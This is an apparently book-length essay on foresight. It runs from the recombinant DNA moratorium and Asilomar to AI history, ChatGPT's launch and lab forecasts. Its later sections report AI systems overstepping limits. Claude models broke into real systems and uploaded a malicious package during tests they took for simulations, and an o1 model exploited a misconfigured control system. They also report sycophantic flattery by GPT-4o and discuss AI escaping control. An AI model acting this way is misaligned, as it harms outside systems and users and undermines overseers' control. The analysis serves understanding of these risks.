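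*Recombinant DNA* is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. One method uses an enzyme that cuts DNA at a particular sequence and leaves "sticky" ends. Two pieces cut by the same enzyme have matching ends, so the ends pair up when the pieces are mixed, and a second enzyme seals the join. Scientists join a foreign gene to a *plasmid*, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. Each time the bacterium divides, it copies the foreign gene.

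The milestone was getting bacteria to copy foreign genes in this way, which is called *cloning* a gene. Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) reached it in 1973. People were already discussing possible consequences, including new diseases, medicines made by bacteria, biological weapons and the alteration of human beings.

### The experiment that Berg gave up

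Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, studied SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan in June 1971 during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might spread cancer among people and telephoned Berg. Pollack later described the situation as a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Donald Fredrickson ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, during the controversy that followed.

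*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Berg saw no real danger at first and that Mertz had not seriously considered this danger. Both knew that *E. coli* lives in the human gut and that SV40 causes tumors in hamsters. As narrowed attention would predict, the insiders had the facts, but someone with less at stake recognized the danger. Berg then asked other scientists for their opinions and visited an NIH building dedicated to researchers who had caught fatal diseases through their work. Within months he had dropped the experiment.

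Mertz gave up more than he did, because she might have become the first person to clone a gene. In 1972 she found an easy way to join SV40 DNA to a plasmid. When someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had put the molecules into bacteria, she said she had sterilised them instead. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) quotes her as saying she didn't want to be the person who "created a monster that killed a million people".

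Not everyone was so careful. In January 1973 Berg and others held a meeting on laboratory hazards at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Francis Black of Yale argued there that even five or ten deaths might be "a small price" for the lives that cancer research would save. Berg then tested his staff for antibodies to SV40 and found that all of them had been exposed to the virus, though none reported illness.

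### The moratorium

Boyer described the new cloning method in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of small scientific meetings. Some of the younger scientists were worried, and the two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences asking for an expert panel. Later that year Cohen, Boyer and another of Berg's students, John Morrow, cloned frog DNA in bacteria. Scientists were also telephoning Berg for materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment". When he asked whether they had thought about the risks, he found that they hadn't.

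The academy put Berg in charge of the panel. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment:

- Giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins.
- Joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

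The letter admitted that the concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It also asked the NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting early the next year.

Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Szilard's attempt at voluntary restraint in 1939 had failed, but Berg's panel asked for less. Researchers could continue most of their work and publish all of it, and they knew when the question would be reconsidered. Cohen and Boyer, who were better placed than anyone to do the suspended experiments, had signed the letter.

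### Matching experiments to containment

The meeting took place at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants, including 21 journalists, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the letter, now wanted to end the moratorium with or without guidelines. He complained that nobody could measure the risks. On the last evening, several lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable for an accident, which Berg said "put the fear of God into the audience". The organisers stayed up writing a proposal, and nearly everyone accepted it the next day.

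The final version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, recommends four levels of containment, with stricter levels for experiments of higher estimated risk.

| Risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimal** | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
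| **Low** | Cloning frog DNA | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces a spray |
| **Moderate** | Cloning DNA from monkeys or other mammals | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| **High** | Making a very dangerous human germ resistant to more antibiotics | Air locks, showers, filtered air, treated waste, thoroughly tested bacteria |

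Mammal DNA ranked as riskier than frog DNA because it seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Some experiments, such as cloning toxin genes or DNA from the most harmful germs, were too dangerous for any existing laboratory.

The weakened bacteria were the cleverest part of the scheme. Suppose that bacteria escape from a laboratory in one experiment out of 1,000, and that an escaped weakened strain has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving outside. If the two are independent, the chance of both is

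0.001 × 0.000001 = 0.000000001, or one in a billion.

These numbers are invented, but they show why the participants thought that special bacteria could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". But the two barriers may not be independent, because a careless technician might both leave the door open and use the wrong strain.

The NIH issued guidelines based on this scheme on 23 June 1976. They were compulsory only for institutions that received NIH funding, but the NIH was the field's main funder. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) says that private companies followed them voluntarily.

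### What the meeting left out

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of people and biological warfare. He called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare", but said the meeting was not designed to deal with that.

*The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) reports that the meeting's working group on plasmids called military use perhaps the greatest hazard of all and asked for a treaty to forbid it. The organisers left this out. When someone asked why, Baltimore said that participants were split over whether it was a practical question or a philosophical one about free inquiry. By then the Soviet Union had begun a secret programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA, and members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved.

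So the warning was timely and accurate, and it reached the people running the meeting. They probably couldn't have stopped a secret Soviet programme, but they could have included a paragraph condemning such weapons. (In 1980 the countries in the Biological Weapons Convention, which had come into force a month after Asilomar, agreed that it covered recombinant DNA.)

Leaving out the alteration of human genes is easier to defend, because that still needed further breakthroughs and so wasn't really an immediate consequence. The public was worried about it all the same. The organisers briefly considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who would decide how to use the technology, but they did not invite him.

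Commerce was a much more immediate consequence, and people in the field had foreseen it. Peter Lobban, a Stanford student, had proposed in 1969 that bacteria could make human hormones. In May 1974 the New York Times reported that bacteria might make insulin. An official in Stanford's licensing office read the article and persuaded Cohen to apply for a patent on the cloning method. Stanford filed the application in November 1974, during the moratorium that Cohen and Boyer had endorsed.

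Berg was horrified when he learned of the patent, a few weeks before the meeting. Cobb (2025) argues in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that if it had become widely known, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich quick. Cohen said he would not profit personally, and later argued that Stanford could use the patent to make companies follow the safety rules. But when Robert Helling, who had worked with him on the first cloning experiments, asked about the patent at Asilomar, Cohen refused to discuss it. The summary statement says only that "serious problems may arise" from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture.

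Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976, and several laboratories were soon racing to clone the insulin gene. In January 1977 a researcher at UCSF began using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, apparently by mistake. His colleagues discovered the breach on 4 February, but the laboratory kept working with the cloned genes for some time before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory found that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

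The comparison with 1974 is useful because the technique, the main funder and some of the people were the same. One obvious difference was that money and priority now depended on being first. A breach in one laboratory isn't much evidence, though, and the rules still had some effect. Genentech made its insulin gene artificially, partly because the guidelines were stricter about natural human DNA.

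### Whether the pause was wise

The microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall conclude that the fears of monstrous microbes "appear to have been greatly overstated". This is their overall judgement, not a test result, and the precautions may be part of the reason nothing went wrong. But the NIH began relaxing its rules in late 1978, and if the rules alone had prevented an epidemic, we would expect some trouble afterwards. The lack of trouble is a fairly good reason to think the danger was small, although the NIH relaxed the rules partly because new findings suggested that bacteria couldn't use most natural genes from higher organisms.

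People still disagree about how to judge the pause. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that the historian Luis Campos described three competing accounts at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar: that the pause was a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of research, or an elitist attempt to avoid outside regulation.

Watson held the second view, calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response". The outcome supports him, but nobody knew it in 1974. Hindsight bias can make people look foolish for heeding a warning, though it usually does this to people who ignored one. The pause delayed some experiments by about seven months, which was worth accepting for even a 1% chance of preventing a contagious form of cancer.

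The charge of avoiding regulation is more serious. The historian Susan Wright, in an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, calls the meeting "inherently political". She argues that the NIH had already decided to develop voluntary controls, and that the organisers had to exclude the most fundamental questions to support that decision. Cobb also writes that participants accepted the rules because they feared the federal government would impose harsher ones.

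These motives were probably real, but they can't be the whole explanation. Berg dropped his experiment in 1971 and Mertz gave up the chance to be first in 1972, before there was much regulation to avoid. And if the aim was to keep outsiders away, the effort nearly backfired. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some research for three months while a board of residents studied it, and by 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills.

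Outside regulation may also have been less harmful than the scientists feared. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) finds that local rules around Boston helped the biotechnology industry operate there. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but led the public to distrust them.

The anniversary meeting was meant to be broader than the first. Its 300 participants included social scientists, activists and many young researchers, and they did discuss weapons. They published 27 statements but no single set of rules. Cobb notes that they never debated modifying human embryos, although nobody had ruled the topic out. The narrow agenda in 1975 excluded important subjects, but it probably also allowed the participants to reach an agreement in three and a half days.

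### Why biologists were able to pause

Only a handful of laboratories could do this work in 1975. Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that the work could be kept more or less under control because "a very tiny number of people" were involved, and that this would be hard to repeat now that the tools are cheap and widespread. The NIH could also set standards for most American laboratories because it paid for their research. Both conditions support the view that other communities foresaw the consequences but couldn't act. But only a few laboratories were working on fission in early 1939, and they failed to agree, so having few laboratories is not enough.

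The feared disease would have struck the researchers first. This supports the organisational explanation, because a warning is harder to discount when it concerns your own health. Similarly, General Groves paid attention to radiation when it threatened air crews but not when it threatened people in Japan. The recombinant DNA case also fits the explanation of narrowed attention, because biologists were used to thinking about infections and so could notice a dangerous germ more easily than a patent or a weapons programme.

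Rewards for being first make warnings easier to dismiss, and there was little commercial rivalry when the moratorium began. This also supports the organisational explanation, as does the breach at UCSF, which happened after rivalry had grown.

The participants at Asilomar didn't know whether the danger was real, and they gave that as their reason for being careful. Uncertainty doesn't always prevent people from acting, at least when they can name a specific way things could go wrong. The case therefore gives less support to the view that nobody could have known the consequences.

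One case cannot show which of these four conditions mattered. If each can be present or absent, there are 16 combinations, and the moratorium is an example of only one. Other factors, such as memories of the atomic bomb and the Vietnam War, may have mattered just as much. The moratorium may also have depended on Berg himself, since another professor might have told Pollack to mind his own business.

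### The Human Genome Project's ethics programme

The biologists at Asilomar spent a few days considering the consequences of their work, whereas the Human Genome Project, which sequenced the human genome between 1990 and 2003, funded years of research into the consequences of its own. Watson, the project's first director at the NIH, had announced in 1988 that part of the money would go to ethics. The programme on ethical, legal and social implications received about 3% of the NIH's genome budget at first and 5% later.

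The Human Genome Project's program on ethical, legal and social implications paid for research on privacy, genetic testing and discrimination, and trained many of the scholars who now work on these subjects. In 1995 its working group helped write recommendations to stop health insurers from using genetic information against people.

Critics objected that the programme could pay a lawyer to study discrimination but couldn't change the project's plans or make the government adopt a policy. It also depended on money from the project whose effects it was studying. The criticism is fair, although the project's own leaders couldn't have regulated insurers either. In 2008, thirteen years after the recommendations, Congress passed a law against genetic discrimination by health insurers and employers, but the law doesn't cover life insurance.

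## Artificial intelligence: what researchers and labs foresaw, 1950–2026

The first AI researchers had no moratorium and no ethics programme. Bostrom criticises them because most never considered that machines might become more intelligent than people, and most did not think their work might be dangerous. These criticisms need to be tested separately, because a researcher could look forward to machines surpassing people without seeing any danger in it.

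### The step beyond human intelligence

The best support for the first charge is a lecture that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote in 1957. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their conclusion that the problems machines could handle would one day be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". The quoted passages go no further, as Bostrom would expect. Simon and Newell had already imagined a machine that surpassed every human at chess, but they don't seem to have asked what would happen if one surpassed every human at designing computers.

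In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann described machines that build more complex machines, and said that above a certain size the process could become "explosive". Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the computer, said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) collects both statements. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another warning Turing gave in 1951, that even if we could keep such machines subservient by turning off the power, we would feel greatly humbled as a species.

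Neither man belonged to the group that gave the field its name. The 1955 proposal for that group's 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College said that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, but its few sentences on the subject don't discuss where the improvement would end. Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the proposal, went further in a 1961 survey of the field. He wrote that intelligent machines would quite possibly dominate the coming era, but then said that his purpose was not to guess about the future. This is a good example of narrowed attention, because he had the thought and put it aside to get on with his subject.

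He returned to the subject in September 1966, in a passage reprinted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. He wrote that once programs can really improve themselves, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". He doubted whether people could keep control of the machines, and thought that even if they did, the presence of superior beings would utterly change human life.

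Darrach (1970), in the Life magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, quotes Minsky as predicting a machine of average human intelligence within three to eight years. It would reach genius level a few months later, and a few months after that its powers would be "incalculable". Other researchers told Darrach that fifteen years was more realistic, but he reports that they all expected such a machine. Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him, and the article is careless enough to give Turing's first name as "Ronald". Still, the general idea matches what Minsky himself had published four years earlier.

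The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge judged that very few people in the 1950s saw superhuman machines coming, and that there was some recognition in the 1960s (*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*), which seems about right. Bostrom may well be correct about most of the field, since these quotations survive because they contain the idea, and nobody has collected the papers that don't mention it. But he is wrong to suggest that the pioneers "could not grasp" it, because one of the most prominent of them had published the idea within ten years of the Dartmouth meeting.

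### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

The record on the second charge, about danger, is clearer because two scientists argued about it in the journal *Science*. Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it and so must always remain under their control.

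Wiener's main evidence was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. The program adjusted the weights it gave to different features of a position according to which had led to wins, so its programmer could not predict how it would play. Wiener accepted that people could probably understand any machine's behaviour eventually, but he worried that they might not understand it until the machine had finished its task.

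A machine only needs to be faster than people, not cleverer, for this to happen. In one of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner, who learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. He compared such machines to the magic in fairy tales, which grants exactly what people ask for. If we can't intervene once a machine has started, he wrote, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He also warned that a machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted.

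Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had attended the Dartmouth meeting, wrote the checkers program. He replied in *Science* four months later. In an extract in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he says that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argues that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or derived from those by rules the programmer supplied.

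Samuel may have been right that his program had no will, but Wiener's argument didn't depend on it having one. The genie in the stories is dangerous because it takes wishes literally, and a machine that follows its instructions exactly is dangerous for the same reason. In the bottle factory example, the machine had only the goals its owner gave it, and it still ruined him. Samuel also had particular reason to doubt that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, because he had given his program a way to learn and it became a better player than he was.

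Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two years later he told the business magazine Fortune that people would write programs to make one machine design a more powerful one (Burck, 1964, *Will the computer outwit man?*). So he had also imagined the step beyond human intelligence, but he thought people would stay on top because they would have to understand more and more to give such instructions. He put the chance of a machine copying the brain and acting independently at about that of every American having a heart attack on the same night.

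*The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981) describes Wiener's later worry as an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears as largely unjustified. Nothing very terrible had happened by 1981, but this was weak evidence against Wiener, because he had given no date and had said that the brain would remain better at some level for a long time. Samuel also notes that in 1952 Wiener had seen no great harm in computers, because he thought they would always be much simpler than brains. To his credit, Wiener changed his mind when machines began to learn.

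### The association that Good wanted

In 1959 I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, described the "explosion" of machines designing better machines. According to Muehlhauser, he added that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which Bostrom quotes, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

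In 1970 he explained why switching it off might not work. The machine could recommend well-paid older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs as its operators, and then replace them with robots. Minsky told Darrach, more simply, that nobody would dare to switch off a system that ran the economy or defended the country.

Good also proposed founding an association so that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980. Founding one would have cost little. American AI researchers did found a professional society in 1979, but it did not set up a panel on the long-term future of AI until 2008. The panel met at Asilomar, deliberately imitating the biologists. Its chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* that members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control.

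A few people described the next step and its danger in time, but the field did not take up their warnings. It is hard to argue that nobody heard them. Wiener published in one of the most widely read scientific journals, and his chief opponent answered him there. Fortune assumed its readers already knew about the fear of being outwitted by computers. Burck even argued that because warnings existed, people were unlikely to overlook them. That was rather optimistic, as the later cases of the NASA engineers and Metcalfe's memo showed.

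Doubt explains the lack of preparation better for some years than for others. In 1970 the researchers Darrach interviewed expected human-level machines within about fifteen years, so by their own estimate it was time to prepare. After that, progress disappointed them and governments cut funding, and a researcher in 1980 had good reason to think the problem could wait. A safety researcher would also have had nothing dangerous to study, because the programs of the time could barely follow a nursery rhyme. But the field still had the resources to set up Good's association, just as physicists had time to spend an afternoon thinking about the bomb.

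### ChatGPT

People at the companies that build AI today have read Good and Bostrom, and several of the founders say they started their companies because of AI's dangers. They are unlikely to have missed the big consequences, but they have a weaker record of foreseeing smaller, more immediate ones.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions in ordinary language, on 30 November 2022. Staff called it a research preview. *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (Hao and Warzel, 2023) reports that employees bet on how many people would be using it after a week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. OpenAI's servers crashed repeatedly, and the company had to divert computing power from research to keep the service running.

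In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it*, members of the team told Heaven (2023) that the technology was not very new, since customers had been able to use a similar model for most of the year. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that the staff spent so much time with these models that they forgot how surprising outsiders would find them. This is an unusual kind of narrowed attention, because it came from knowing more than anyone else about what the model could do.

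However, OpenAI had foreseen one of the main consequences. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced an earlier OpenAI model, listed spam, phishing and fraudulent academic essays among possible misuses. Schools had received no notice when students began handing in essays written by ChatGPT two and a half years later. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and dropped the ban four months later.

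At the end of January OpenAI offered teachers a tool for detecting AI-written text. By OpenAI's own figures, the tool flagged 26% of AI-written passages and 9% of human-written ones. Suppose ChatGPT wrote 20 of 100 essays. The tool would flag about 5 of those and 7 of the 80 that students wrote themselves, so most of the students whose essays it flagged would be innocent. OpenAI withdrew the tool in July because it was inaccurate.

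Another consequence was a race between companies. OpenAI's 2018 charter had warned that competition could leave too little time for safety. Hao and Warzel report that OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out partly because of a rumour that Anthropic, a rival lab, was about to release a chatbot. Google and Microsoft then rushed to release their own within months. OpenAI had helped start the kind of race it had warned about, with a product that none of the people betting expected to be very popular.

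### The update that flattered people

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version praised bad ideas, agreed with people's doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). (*Sycophancy* is the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear.)

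Labs train a model partly by scoring its answers and making the high-scoring kind more likely. The update added a score based on whether users had clicked a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the main score, which had been keeping flattery in check. Invented numbers show how it could happen. Suppose that an honest answer gets 8 points on the main score and 5 from users, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If the users' score has weight *w* and the main score has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

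8 − 3*w* for the honest answer, and 6 + 3*w* for the flattering one.

The honest answer wins as long as *w* is below one third. Above that, training favours flattery, although nobody has asked for it.

OpenAI's tests did not catch the sycophancy. The automated test results were good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company released the new version because users were happy with it, which it called the wrong decision.

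The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem, because people who enjoy flattery will say that they like it. Meta had the same trouble when it measured how often teenagers came back. Sycophancy was already a known risk. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had found that people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, and that training on their preferences can make models more sycophantic. OpenAI's published rules for its models already prohibited sycophancy, but the company did not test for it, and busy teams give more attention to tests than to written rules. OpenAI also discounted the testers' unease, because a feeling is hard to weigh against favourable numbers.

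### More papers than moderators can read

A lab's success can also create work for people unconnected to the lab. Researchers in physics, mathematics and computing post their papers on arXiv, a free server, usually before any journal has reviewed them. Moderators check that each submission belongs there. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv announced that each person could submit only two papers a month. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, or over 1,300 a day, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

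AI made papers much quicker to write without adding to arXiv's moderators. arXiv called its cap on submissions a stopgap, and so far it has not reduced the total. Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026) that October's total was 42,152, then a record. This isn't very surprising, because a cap of two doesn't stop someone who used to submit one paper a year from submitting one a month, and a team of four can still submit eight if its members take turns.

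People had predicted something close to this. In November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta released Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, and took the public version down after three days of criticism. One critic, the computer scientist Michael Black, warned that its text would slip into real scientific submissions and be hard to detect. He was right that such text would reach submissions, but only partly right about the harm. He expected papers that sounded right but were wrong, while arXiv mostly describes too many papers with too little in them, a problem that checking facts would not solve.

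Nobody at the labs had the task of preparing for this. arXiv had some notice, because in October 2025 its computer science section had stopped accepting survey articles and opinion papers that no journal or conference had reviewed, for much the same reason. But arXiv could not slow the release of better models or charge anyone for their effects. It has to deal with those effects while the labs that make the models also use its collection.

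### Tests that reached real systems

It was much clearer who should have prepared for the accidents of summer 2026. Labs test how well their models can break into computers, normally by giving them a simulated network to attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during such tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed similar accidents with their models, according to CNN (August 2026) and The Indian Express (September 2026).

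Anthropic put only part of the blame on the mistake. It judged that the models had also behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

A small calculation shows why being fairly sure was not good enough. Suppose that a break-in is worth 1 point if the network is simulated and does 100 points of damage if it is real. If there is a 5% chance that it is real, the expected result of going ahead is

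0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05 points.

A careful agent should therefore stop and ask even when it is 95% sure it is in a test. With these numbers, it should go ahead only if the network has less than about a 1% chance of being real.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) had described this kind of failure ten years earlier. It discussed machines that cause damage while pursuing a harmless goal, and machines that don't recognise when their surroundings differ from those they trained in. Its first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic, so the company's leader knew of the warning.

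In an earlier, smaller incident in 2024, OpenAI gave its o1 model a hacking exercise whose target computer had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a badly configured control system and used it to start the target in a way that revealed the answer. In the *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024), OpenAI described the behaviour as benign but said it also showed signs of a model acquiring resources to reach its goal. This resembles the pattern in Vaughan's account of Challenger, in which engineers found early damage, explained it and carried on.

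The forecasts got one detail backwards. Researchers who worried about models noticing tests mostly feared that a model would behave well when it suspected a test and badly when it thought nobody was checking, but here the models mistook the real world for a test. This was probably the easiest consequence to prevent in the AI cases, because someone at each lab was responsible for keeping the tests isolated and could have checked the connection before starting.

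### AI that does AI research

Labs now expect the milestone Good described, AI that can do AI research. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have a system as useful as a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

In November 2026, after examining internal data at Anthropic, the AI evaluation organisation METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. For example, if the length of task a model could manage had been doubling every four months, it would have grown 8-fold in a year, but at twice the pace it would grow 64-fold.

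The estimate is for well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success, but a lot of research consists of deciding what to try. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. That may be true, but outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. METR also said that Anthropic's own risk report in August had understated the acceleration, which suggests that a company can describe a change as smaller than it is even while going through it.

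The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the forecasters who wrote it now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a lot. Previously, even the forecaster who expected such AI soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. If that lab is Anthropic, their forecast is not independent of METR's finding.

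Forecasts that move by a year or more in one update could move back again, but that uncertainty is no longer a strong reason to wait. For the planner in the earlier example, preparing became worthwhile at a probability of about 22%, and this entire range is above that.

How much time there will be afterwards depends on whether research gets harder faster than researchers get better. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research in 12 months. If each further doubling takes the same amount of work, the next will take 6 months, the one after that 3 months, and so on. This infinite series adds up to only 24 months, so progress would be explosive until something else, such as a shortage of chips, stopped it. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, every doubling takes 12 months and progress is fast but steady. If each takes three times as much, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27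 months, and progress slows down. Nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth, and a government that had planned for steady progress would be in serious trouble if progress were explosive.

### Plans for the period afterwards

The fullest attempt to describe this period comes from outside the labs. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. If the last century had happened ten times as fast, the bombing of Hiroshima would have come about eight months after the discovery of fission, and Szilard's campaign for secrecy would have lasted a week or two.

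They list decisions that could come in quick succession, including how to handle new weapons of mass destruction, leaders who use AI to seize power, claims on resources in space, and digital beings that might deserve moral consideration. They argue that we can't leave all of these to AI, even though it will be better at solving problems than we are, because some will come before AI is good enough to help and some will be hard to reverse. If a coup succeeds early, for instance, nobody will be in a position to ask a wiser AI for advice later.

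One weakness of a list this broad is that it will contain something resembling whatever happens. It is more useful when it leads to a specific step somebody could take now, such as agreeing on who owns what in space before anyone can get there. Still, a list like this helped the second group of radiologists, and few technical communities have had one before reaching their milestone.

The labs have also published a good deal. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In *Governance of superintelligence*, published the same month, Altman and two colleagues proposed an international agency to inspect the most advanced projects. Amodei said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026)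 discusses AI that escapes control, terrorism, dictatorship and mass unemployment at length.

It is therefore unfair to say that the people at the labs don't see what is coming. Some critics suspect that the warnings are advertising, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful. That may explain a few of the warnings, but it doesn't fit Amodei's 2016 paper, which he wrote when he had no such product to sell. The labs seem, if anything, to have done better with the enormous consequences than with the ordinary ones. They wrote about extinction and mass unemployment, and were then surprised by how many people wanted to talk to a chatbot and how much those people enjoyed flattery. (These cases are partly a selection of things that went wrong, so they can't tell us how often the labs were right about ordinary matters.)

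The labs have also written in more detail about keeping AI systems under control than about what everyone else should do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah and colleagues, 2025) runs to well over a hundred pages. It divides the risks into misuse, misalignment (a model that knowingly acts against its developers' wishes), mistakes, and structural risks, which come from many people and AI systems interacting without any one of them being at fault. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment, which is sensible for engineers, who can't do much about structural risks by changing a model. But the flood of papers at arXiv and a race between labs are both structural risks, and the paper leaves them to other people, whom it cannot identify.

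## What AI labs could do, and whether it works

Labs can choose from many measures, but each is suited to a particular cause of the problem. A better reporting line, for instance, doesn't help if nobody on the team foresaw the consequence. The evidence for most of these measures is thin, and the good evidence is often about a slightly different question from the one a lab would ask.

### Thinking past the goal

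A *premortem* is an exercise in which a team assumes its plan has already gone wrong and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein described the usual procedure in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader announces that the project has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down possible reasons, and then they take turns reading one out until the list is complete. The leader uses the list to improve the plan. People who would normally keep quiet about the boss's plan can criticize it, because finding flaws is their task.

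Klein wrote that *prospective hindsight*, or imagining that an event has already happened, makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. His source was *Back to the Future* (1989), an experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington that did not check whether people's reasons were correct. The researchers asked people to explain events, and separately varied whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain. People gave longer explanations, with more specific events in them, when they took the outcome as certain. Placing it in the past made little difference by itself.

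In a later test, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) gave 178 people a university's plan for handling a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who wrote an ordinary critique or listed pros and cons. Losing confidence is useful if a team is overconfident, but it doesn't show that the participants found the plan's real weaknesses.

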